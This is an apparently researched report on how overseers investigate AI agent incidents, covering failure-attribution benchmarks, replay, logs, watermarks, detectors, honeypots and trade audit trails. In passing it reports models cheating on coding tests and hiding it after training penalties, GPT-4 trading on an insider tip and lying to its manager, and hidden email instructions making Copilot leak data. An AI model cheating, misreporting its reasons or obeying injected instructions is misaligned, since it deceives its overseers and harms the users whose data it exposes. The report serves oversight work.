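| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

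In the logs of the assembled teams, which are shorter, all three of the 2025 methods found the right step less often than a random guess would. EMFA does much better. It starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back to the earlier steps that supplied the information used there. It also looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress. From these it picks at most four suspect steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed.

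Liao and colleagues describe EMFA's step-level results as the best so far. A rival method's own paper reports 52% accuracy for the assembled teams, but Liao and colleagues report only 45.6% for that method, so the test conditions may have differed. Even at 52%, an overseer relying on such a method would name the wrong step nearly half the time.

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. Chen and colleagues tested an AI investigator on Magentic-One runs. It found the step with the decisive error in 8% of cases when that step was in the first third of the run, and in 52% when it was in the last third. If an agent divides a task badly, this may cause no visible trouble until many steps later, when other steps look more suspicious.

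More searching helps models find the causes of failures in very long logs. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* tested a method that keeps a model searching over several rounds. On 50 failures, the method raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 from 0.471 to 0.608, where 1 means the model found every cause and named no false ones. Letting the model continue without the method raised the score only to 0.479.

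High scores on some other tests mean less than they appear to. The 12,326 failures in *Who&When Pro* were made by replaying a successful run up to some step and then injecting an error, so the researchers know exactly where each run went wrong. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that injected errors can be recognisable from their wording alone. For two of the agent systems in that dataset, a simple word-based classifier found the error in 95% to 100% of runs, even though it looked at each step in isolation and couldn't check it against the rest of the log.

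Xu and Gao also trained language models on the answers for one of these systems, in which the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the injected error. The trained models scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. In another dataset, a word-based classifier found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of errors that agents had made by themselves, which are the kind an overseer will usually face when investigating a real incident.

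A method can also score well by exploiting where errors tend to occur. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing tests. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the log's content, such as always naming the first, middle or last step.

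Experts don't always agree on what caused a failure either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible causes. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Under Who&When's definition, the invention is the decisive error, because correcting it would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because until then the team could still have recovered. Both steps pass the but-for test, and the disagreement is about which agent had the duty to prevent the failure. When experts independently labelled the logs for Chen and colleagues, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

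### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay tests a suspected cause directly by rerunning the agent with one step changed. Canale and Soulis built a test around this idea in a simulated online shop where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. They gave AI models the logs of 62 failed runs and asked them to replace the action at one step in each. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement and had the original agent finish the task five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

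The comparison with the original action is essential because agents behave differently from run to run. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. An investigator who changed a step and saw one success might have seen it without the change.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though its lead over the others was not statistically significant. In one run, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models proposed a better email, with which the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead identified a refund one step earlier as the error. With its proposed correction, the agent succeeded in none of five attempts, compared with three of five without it.

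A replacement action can save a run by making up for someone else's earlier error, so its success isn't always evidence that the original action was the mistake. A phone call to the battery maker at 10:02 might have stopped agent 17's sale, but this doesn't make agent 17's failure to phone the main cause of the crash. Canale and Soulis accept that their score measures whether a change works and may not identify the earliest cause.

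Removing a suspected cause is a more direct test than adding a remedy. An investigator could rerun agent 17 from 10:02:14 many times, deleting post 881 from its input in half the runs. Suppose the agent requests a sale in 96% of runs with the post and 3% of runs without it. Because the investigator set the input, Tian and Pearl's simple lower bound for the probability of necessity applies. The bound is (0.96 − 0.03)/0.96, or about 97%, which would be strong evidence that agent 17 sold because of the post.

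A result obtained by replaying an agent's run is reliable only if the replay is accurate. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, the researchers saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state and continued it with a fixed program instead of a language model. With tools failing 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and with tools failing 20% of the time, 20 did. The saved states had omitted the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 continuations matched.

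Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, even when all five differed from the original. An investigator who compared only the copies would have trusted a faulty replay. Investigators can detect this by first replaying the run unchanged and comparing it with the original log. The paper found that none of the replay methods it reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay*, reports how often an unchanged replay matches the original log.

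In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) compared replays with the original runs for 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reproduced 42 runs using the recorded settings, and 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before every step. Most of the mismatches were harmless, such as different expiry times on login credentials. When they ignored the printed text and compared only the databases and test results, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to 4.

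Some differences between reconstructions appeared only when the agent's software took further actions. Liu and Lu had two reconstructions of one run that matched on every check. In each, they ran the same short program, which logged out of a music app and then tried to add a playlist with an older credential. This failed in one reconstruction because the app had issued the same credential at every login, so logging out cancelled the older one too. It worked in the other because the current credential was different, so the older one remained valid.

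Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers, since the same request can produce different outputs. The investigator then has to run each version of the request many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. This still requires the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

The outside world is harder to restore. An investigator who replays a run with one step changed can feed the agent the results recorded in its log up to that step. After that, the log may not contain the results the agent would have received. If agent 17 doesn't sell in the replay and then checks the share price at 10:05, the recorded price is wrong, because agent 17's original sale contributed to the crash that the price reflects.

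### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may include it. If agent 17 wrote "a fire at the main plant will stop production, so sell now", an investigator would have a good idea, without a replay, of why it sold. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI model wrote down a plan to cheat on a programming test by skipping the checks, and then did so. They warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

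Training can make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. According to Ezell and colleagues, the researchers who reported the cheating case also found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide bad behaviour. Anyone who judged such a model by its reasoning might wrongly conclude that it had stopped cheating.

An investigator should give more weight to reasoning that reveals a motive than to reasoning that reveals none. If an agent writes that it plans to sell because of a rumour and then sells, that is good evidence that the rumour motivated the sale, especially if the agent stops selling when the investigator removes the rumour from its input. If the reasoning doesn't mention the rumour, the agent may still have acted on it. The operator may also lack the full reasoning, because some providers show customers only a summary.

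### Sorting the causes of an incident

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for deciding what to look for in these records. It draws on the methods of accident investigators in fields such as aviation, and sorts possible causes into three types:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, its training methods, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
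- Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed something, understood it, chose what to do or carried out the choice. The term describes observable behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

In the invented case, a system factor might be training that left the model too likely to treat confident posts as true. Contextual factors would include the false report and Dana's failure to say which sources to trust. The cognitive error might be in understanding, if agent 17 mistook the forum for a news agency, or in decision-making, if it identified the report as unconfirmed and sold anyway.

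Each type requires different evidence. Dana's instructions and the forum page show the context. A record of changes to the model could show whether it had become more credulous since an earlier version. The agent's reasoning and actions may be relevant to all three.

In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, disclose private data. According to public accounts, Copilot's filters failed to catch the instructions. But Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would need Copilot's logs and reasoning, which Microsoft has not published.

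The framework produces hypotheses but doesn't test them. An investigator who suspects both the model's training and Dana's vague instructions could rerun agent 17 twice, once with clearer instructions and once with an earlier version of the model, to see whether each change prevents the sale. If each change prevents it on its own, both factors are causes under the but-for test, and the operator can choose the cheaper repair.

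### How long to keep the logs

An overseer can't use a log that the operator has deleted. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Both the providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

These logging duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that amendments passed in July moved the start date for a list of sensitive uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The list covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new dates apply to sections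 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the logging duties. Share trading isn't on the list, so the Act would not require a log from agent 17 even in 2028, though market rules require separate records of orders.

How long providers keep records varies. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had sent it and the 30-day limit had applied, the provider would have deleted its record six weeks before anyone looked. Keeping records for six months would have been enough in that case.

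Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for a standard period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They suggest longer periods for agents that handle money, use people's accounts or do other work where harm is more likely or more serious. This seems sensible, because some harms take months to discover, and by then a provider may have deleted the logs.

Text logs take up little storage space. At roughly four characters per token, a log of 286,000 tokens is just over a megabyte, so a one-terabyte drive could hold more than 800,000 of them. Saving every model input in full can make logs much larger, because an agent's software sends the model the whole record again at each step. If each of 156 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final record has 156,000 tokens, while separate copies of every input would total about 12 million. Storing only what each step added avoids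 this duplication. Screenshots take up more space than text, and one megabyte of them per step would make the 156,000-token log more than 200 times larger.

Privacy is a stronger reason to delete logs. A complete record of an agent's inputs may contain its user's emails, medical questions and passwords, along with messages from people who never agreed to deal with an AI. Thieves would value this record, and a court or government could demand it for reasons unrelated to the agent. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include only redacted logs, with fuller versions available to investigators who need them.

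Companies can also delete sensitive text without losing the protection of a hash chain if the software builds the chain from a digest of each entry's text instead of the text itself. The chain will still pass its checks as long as the company keeps the digest. If the broker kept a copy of agent 42's order, an investigator can calculate its digest and confirm that it matches the one in the log. The software should add a long random number to each text before calculating the digest, because otherwise someone could guess a short message such as "sell 10,000 shares" and test the guess against the digest. The broker would need a copy of that number to prove the match.

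An operator could keep the times, agents, order numbers and parent tasks for several years, and the full inputs for six months, or longer if someone reports a problem. If a worker sued two years after the job cuts, agent 17's log would still show that the agent had requested the sale and on whose behalf, but not that it had read post 881.

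## Telling AI activity from human activity

The operator of the agent that posted the false report has no reason to hand over a log, or even to admit that an agent wrote the post. The forum has only the text, the account's history and its server records. With this evidence, an overseer can look for a mark that the AI's provider put into the content, or for signs in the writing and behaviour that a machine produced them.

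### Signed content credentials

A content credential is a signed note inside a file that records where the file came from and what software has done to it. The most common format is C2PA, named after the industry group that developed it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers, photo editors and AI companies use it. When an AI service creates a picture, its software writes a statement such as "made with this product" and adds a digest of the picture. It signs both with the company's private key and stores the result in the file's metadata, which doesn't show in the picture. Anyone can check the signature and recalculate the digest.

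A valid credential proves that someone with the key signed a statement about a picture and that nobody has changed the picture since. Suppose a battery maker answers a false report of a fire at its plant with photographs of the undamaged building, taken with a camera that signs its pictures. Investors could confirm that the photographs came from such a camera and that nobody had retouched them, but they would need other evidence that the building was the company's plant. A genuine photograph of a different fire, posted with a false caption, would pass the same check.

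Files lose their credentials easily. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. People do all of these without meaning to hide anything, so a missing credential is no evidence that a person made the picture. A forum post is plain text with no file attached, so the false report would need a different kind of mark.

### Statistical watermarks

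A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and often several words would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can test for.

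Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published a method called SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. The method doesn't affect the model's training and changes only how the software picks each word, which works like a knockout tournament:

1. The software draws a set of candidate words at random from those the model proposes. Likelier words come up more often, and the same word can appear several times.
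2. The key and the preceding few words give each candidate a score for every round, such as 0 or 1.
3. The candidates compete in pairs. The higher score wins, and chance decides ties.
4. The winner of the last round becomes the next word of the text.

A detector tests a text by recalculating the scores of its words, which doesn't require the model. In text that a person wrote, about half the words score 1 by chance. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is only one round and that 60% of the words in a watermarked text score 1. In a 20-word text, that is 12 words, and human text of the same length reaches 12 about a quarter of the time. Human text reaches 60% about 0.3% of the time at 200 words, and less than one time in a billion at 1,000 words. A detector could therefore provide much stronger evidence about a long report on the fire than about a one-line post.

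The watermark is also weaker when the model has little choice about what to write next, as in computer code and factual statements such as "2 + 2 = 4".

A positive result shows that one provider's model probably chose many of the words. It doesn't identify the agent, because according to Anthropic the watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Each provider has its own key, so an investigator may have to ask several providers. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers. Anthropic doesn't list people bringing a lawsuit, such as the 300 workers, among those groups.

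A text watermark survives copying and pasting and can survive light editing. *ByteMark* (2026) tested SynthID on text from three models after deleting about 15% of the words or inserting random ones. A randomly chosen watermarked text still scored higher than a randomly chosen human text more than 99.8% of the time. But a detector with a threshold suited to unedited text may miss many edited texts.

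Rewriting does much more damage to a watermark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of 59 texts that had a detectable SynthID watermark. The set-up had detected only 20% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, so the experiment doesn't show the method at its best. But Anthropic also accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

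As with credentials, a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A watermark check would not have identified the false tip to the Philadelphia police as AI-written, because Anthropic had not yet begun to watermark Claude Haiku 4.5's text.

### The EU's marking duties

Companies are adding these marks now largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. "Deployers", the people and organisations that use such systems, must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Special rules apply to text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

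Both duties have applied since August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on December 2 that the extension had ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

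The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. By November 18 it had 266 signatories, and 103 of them had signed the section on marking, according to the Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Because the marking duty falls on providers, even a dishonest user of a large provider's model gets watermarked output. The labelling duty depends on the user, and someone using a report to push down a share price won't label it. As with identifiers, no rule can guarantee a watermark on text from an open-weight model.

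### Classifiers, timing and behaviour

If a text has no mark, an overseer can use a text classifier, a program that learns differences in style from many examples of human and AI writing and then gives each new text a score. Anthropic mentions, for example, that AI models overuse the word "quietly". These habits change with each new model, and people who read a lot of AI text may pick them up, so a classifier's error rates can go out of date. Style can still be informative. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that identified with 97% accuracy which of five companies' models had written a text, though deciding whether a person wrote it is a different task.

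An account's behaviour may be better evidence of AI activity than its prose, as with MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of continuous activity. Websites can also record the order of a visitor's actions and the pauses between them. Pasquini and colleagues describe research that used such records to identify which of 14 models powered a browsing agent. But ordinary scripts also work fast and run without breaks, so these signs are more useful for telling machines from people than for telling agents from older kinds of bot.

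Hackers' agents may be harder to recognise. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect these agents to vary their methods more than conventional attack software does, so any telltale pattern would soon be out of date. Such agents could also blend in with those a company runs on its own network.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of humans. A forum runs it on a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to agents.

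| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 990 |
| Humans | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flags (9%) are correct. The detector rarely flags any given person by mistake, but most of its flags are still wrong because people far outnumber agents.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of agents among the accounts tested. If half the accounts belonged to agents, 99% of the flags would be correct. So a detector that is useless for screening a whole forum can still be useful for checking one suspicious account. If other evidence already made it 50% likely that an agent posted the false report, a flag would raise the probability to 99%.

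If the forum ran a second detector with the same error rates on the 10,980 flagged accounts, it would flag about 980 agents and 100 humans, and 91% of those flags would be right. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two classifiers that both judge style would probably flag the same people, such as those who write in a stiff, formulaic way, so a style test is better paired with a timing test.

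Watermark detectors also wrongly flag human text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* reports a false positive rate of 5.4% for SynthID in its set-up, and one of the wrongly flagged texts was a standard sentence for typing tests. If one text in a thousand were watermarked, fewer than 2% of the texts flagged by a detector with that rate would be watermarked, even if it caught every watermark. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more watermarked texts.

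### Decoy systems

A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders put online to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it, so defenders don't have to separate attackers from ordinary users. They still have to tell AI agents from human hackers and from scripts that attack every computer they can reach.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a system that the research group Palisade ran to detect AI agents among intruders. Palisade set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses and planted instructions in the text visible to intruders. An ordinary script can't understand such instructions, but an agent might obey them. To tell agents from people, Palisade also measured how quickly the intruder responded. In its own tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read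 and type. An intruder that obeyed the instructions counted as a potential agent, and one that also responded quickly counted as a confirmed agent. Speed alone would not have been enough, because most ordinary scripts are just as fast.

In about three months the system recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. In one of the eight cases, the intruder often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect the intruder was a human who happened to follow the instructions. By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 cases came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

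With more than 16 million attempts, a test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would produce about 17 false flags, more than the 14 cases Palisade found. The planted instructions may well be more reliable than that, but the slow intruder shows that false flags can happen.

The system probably also missed some agents. Pasquini and colleagues point out that agents have become better at detecting and rejecting planted instructions. A model that reasons at length before each step could be too slow to pass the speed test. Hackers who choose their targets carefully have little reason to visit a random vulnerable server. Palisade's numbers are therefore good evidence that agents made up a tiny share of indiscriminate attacks up to 2025, but weak evidence about targeted attacks or about late 2026.

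Newer decoys can work even if an agent ignores planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues built fake services that give out fake passwords only after an intruder does something revealing, such as writing a short record of a change. They compared the writing with samples from known models and used any model name the intruder gave. They identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, which could help defenders profile attackers. But all the intruders were agents, so the tests didn't measure how often the method would mistake a human for an agent.

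### Estimating the AI share of many texts

An overseer can estimate how much of a large collection of texts is AI-generated without deciding which texts are. Suppose the word "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 21 of every 1,000 that AI writes. If it appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in the collection, the AI share, a, has to satisfy:

- 4 = 1 × (1 − a) + 21 × a

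This gives a = 3/20, or 15%. In practice, researchers use many words and find the share that best fits all the words' frequencies.

The estimate gives almost no information about whether AI wrote a particular sentence. In this example, 99.6% of sentences don't contain "meticulous", and about 15% of those come from AI, the same share as in the whole collection. The method works because random variation between sentences averages out over thousands of them.

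Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced this approach in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), using peer reviews for AI conferences. They measured human word frequencies in reviews written before ChatGPT's release and AI word frequencies in model-generated reviews. They estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews submitted after the release. In a later study, *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), they put the share as high as 22% for computer science papers by September 2024. AI use has spread since then, so the current share is probably higher.

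These estimates depend on knowing how people and AI models write. If people start to use "meticulous" more often because they have read it in AI text, the method will count some of their writing as AI-generated. If researchers take their AI samples from an old model, they may fail to detect text from newer models.

Small shares are especially hard to estimate. In the forum example, the detector flagged 1.098% of accounts. If it wrongly flags exactly 1% of humans, then agents hold 0.1% of the accounts. But if the true rate of wrong flags is 0.9%, the same number of flags means that agents hold 0.2%, so a change of a tenth of a percentage point in that rate doubles the estimate.

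Music streaming has a much higher base rate. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. At that base rate, about 99% of the flags from a detector with the forum example's error rates would be correct. AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of what people play on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent, so a platform also has to check whether the listeners are human. The upload figure excludes songs that people made with some help from AI.

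### Mistaking human direction for autonomy

On Moltbook, the social network for agents, it is easy to mistake something a person did for an agent's own decision. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts running the site's 1.5 million agents, and that journalists found people could post as any agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by contrast, assumes that "there are no human users in the interaction loop". *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check whether every account was non-human, so it limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

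Li tried to separate autonomous accounts on Moltbook from human-directed ones by the timing of their posts. Most agents there run on OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, at least four hours apart. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will disrupt the pattern. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 8 hours have an average of 5 hours and a standard deviation of 2, so the coefficient is 0.4. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours have the same average but a coefficient of 1.6.

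Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The 54.8% figure seems to be the source of the 54% that Shambaugh cites, but it is a share of those accounts, not of all activity on the site.

The lower figure probably undercounts autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has a fixed probability p of finding something worth posting. Over time, its coefficient of variation will approach √(1 − p). If p is 60%, the coefficient is about 0.63, and Li's method would class the agent as unclear even though nobody intervened. Only agents that post at more than three quarters of their wake-ups would count as autonomous. The higher figure could also include some unattended agents, for example if their owners switch off their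 computers for days at a time.

Li had no accounts already known to be run by a person or by an agent, so the main check was a shutdown of the site, after which every account had to log in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, and concludes that people came back first. But Li elsewhere attributes a rise in accounts with regular timing over the next few days to scheduled agents coming back before people. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. The 54.8% is best treated as a rough estimate.

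Some of Li's other evidence doesn't depend on this classification. Four accounts posted about 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all in one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This suggests that one person was running all four with a script, though the comments varied enough that Li doesn't rule out several operators. The accounts were clearly automated, but that doesn't mean an AI decided to flood the site.

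An agent that runs unattended may still be carrying out a person's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that Moltbook agents follow files in which their creators set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If a creator uses this file to instruct an agent to promote a cryptocurrency, the agent may post at regular intervals for weeks without further instructions. A timing test would class the agent as autonomous, even though its creator decided that it should promote the cryptocurrency.

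### Mixed authorship

Often the question "human or AI?" has no single answer, because people and models did different parts of the work. The false report about the fire could have come about in any of these ways:

| How the post came about | Who chose the claim | Who chose most of the words | Who decided to post it | Would it have a watermark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it and a model corrected the spelling | Person | Person | Person | Probably too faint to detect |
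| A person wrote it in Polish and a model translated it | Person | Model | Person | Yes |
| A person gave a model the claim and asked for a full report | Person | Model | Person | Yes |
| An operator told an agent to spread the claim | Operator | Model | Operator | Yes |
| An operator told an agent to make money, and it invented the claim | Agent | Model | Agent | Yes |

The last column applies when the post is long and the provider watermarks its text. A watermark detector would return the same result in the last four cases, because the model chose most of the words in each. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

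Which step of the activity matters depends on who is investigating. A forum that bans automated accounts needs to know who decided to post. A prosecutor who suspects fraud cares most about who chose the claim, so a person who invented a story about a fire would gain little by proving that a model translated it. Under the AI Act, the duty to label a text can depend on whether a person reviewed it and took editorial responsibility.

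Each question about a post's origin needs its own evidence. A watermark or classifier can help show who chose the words, and timing and login records can help show whether software posted them. To learn who chose the claim, an investigator usually needs the operator's instructions and the agent's log. Shambaugh had neither for MJ Rathbun, so he could only give probabilities. An overseer with incomplete evidence can do the same, for example by reporting that a model probably wrote the post and that software published it, but nobody yet knows who chose the claim.

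## Tracing market moves to trading agents

Share trading leaves fuller records than forum posting does. If the battery maker's shares trade in the United States, regulators can find out which customers sold in the minutes after the false report, through which brokers and at what prices. They need other evidence to learn why those customers sold and how the price would have moved otherwise.

### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

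The main US record is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule requiring it in 2012, and the exchanges completed the database in 2024. It collected 154 trillion events that year, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

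Exchanges and brokers report each order's origin to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), along with every transfer between firms and every change, cancellation and execution. Each firm gives the order its own number, and the CAT links these numbers into a single history. Suppose a broker received order 5530 from agent 42, to sell 10,000 shares, and sent 6,000 to one exchange and 4,000 to another. The CAT would connect both sales to the original order.

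The CAT also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one customer's trading across several brokers. An amendment in January 2026 ended the collection of names and addresses, and regulators must now ask the broker to find out whose code it is. Because the code identifies a customer rather than a piece of software, a firm's 40 trading agents could all appear under the same code.

The SEC may soon take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In 2016 it expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. On November 20 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself and collect substantially the same information (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Comments are due by January 25, 2027, so the existing rule still applies (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*).

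The proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds. Trading programs can react much faster than that, so these timestamps can't always show which firm's agent responded to the other's. An exchange can usually put the orders it received in the right sequence, because its own system timed them all.

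### Europe's codes for algorithms

Each transaction report from an investment firm in the EU must also identify the people and algorithms within the firm that were responsible for the investment decision and for its execution. This rule appears in *Article 26 Obligation to report transactions*, from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

Field 57 holds the code for the algorithm that decided to buy or sell. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the UK regulator's copy of the rule, requires a different code for each set of program code or trading strategy. The firm must use the same code whatever the algorithm trades and can never give it to another algorithm. According to the legal database Better Regulation, field 59 holds the code for the algorithm that chose where to send the order or set other conditions for its execution. Exchanges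 and other trading venues must keep both kinds of code for all orders, including those that never led to a trade.

Suppose the battery maker's shares trade in Frankfurt, and agent 17 belongs to an investment firm that trades with its own money. The firm's report might show "NEWS-17" in field 57 and "SLICER-3" in field 59. A regulator could then see that one program decided to sell and another divided the sale into small orders. But if a private investor's agent sends an order through a broker, nobody at the broker makes the decision, so the broker leaves the decision field blank, as the FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* explains. The agent then doesn't appear in the record.

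Even a complete report doesn't show which model an AI agent runs on. "NEWS-17" is the firm's own label, so two firms whose agents use the same model will report unrelated codes. A regulator can't tell from these reports that the same model's behavior led to both firms' sales. The report also has no field for what the agent had read, so the regulator would still need the agent's action log to connect the sale to post 881 on the investors' forum.

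An agent's explanation for a trade is a poor substitute for the log. In a 2023 experiment at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to perform. When GPT-4 received an illegal insider tip about a merger, it often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason. The record of its inputs contained the tip, and its private reasoning often mentioned the tip, but a transaction report would include neither the inputs nor the reasoning.

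The boundary between human and algorithmic trading creates further gaps in tracing. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that software which only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count as algorithmic trading, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. If Dana asks a chatbot what to do about the fire and then types in the order herself, the report will normally name Dana. The briefing also acknowledges that supervisors struggle to tell which strategy produced an order when a firm runs several algorithms at once. Some firms count their trading across many instruments and markets as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands.

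Firms' internal records can fill some of these gaps. ESMA's non-binding supervisory briefing lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that may call for new tests. Firms must record the time of every material change, and a firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for following the rules. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* adds that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That may be hard. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned in its 2026 oversight report that the results of an agent's multi-step reasoning can be difficult to trace or explain.

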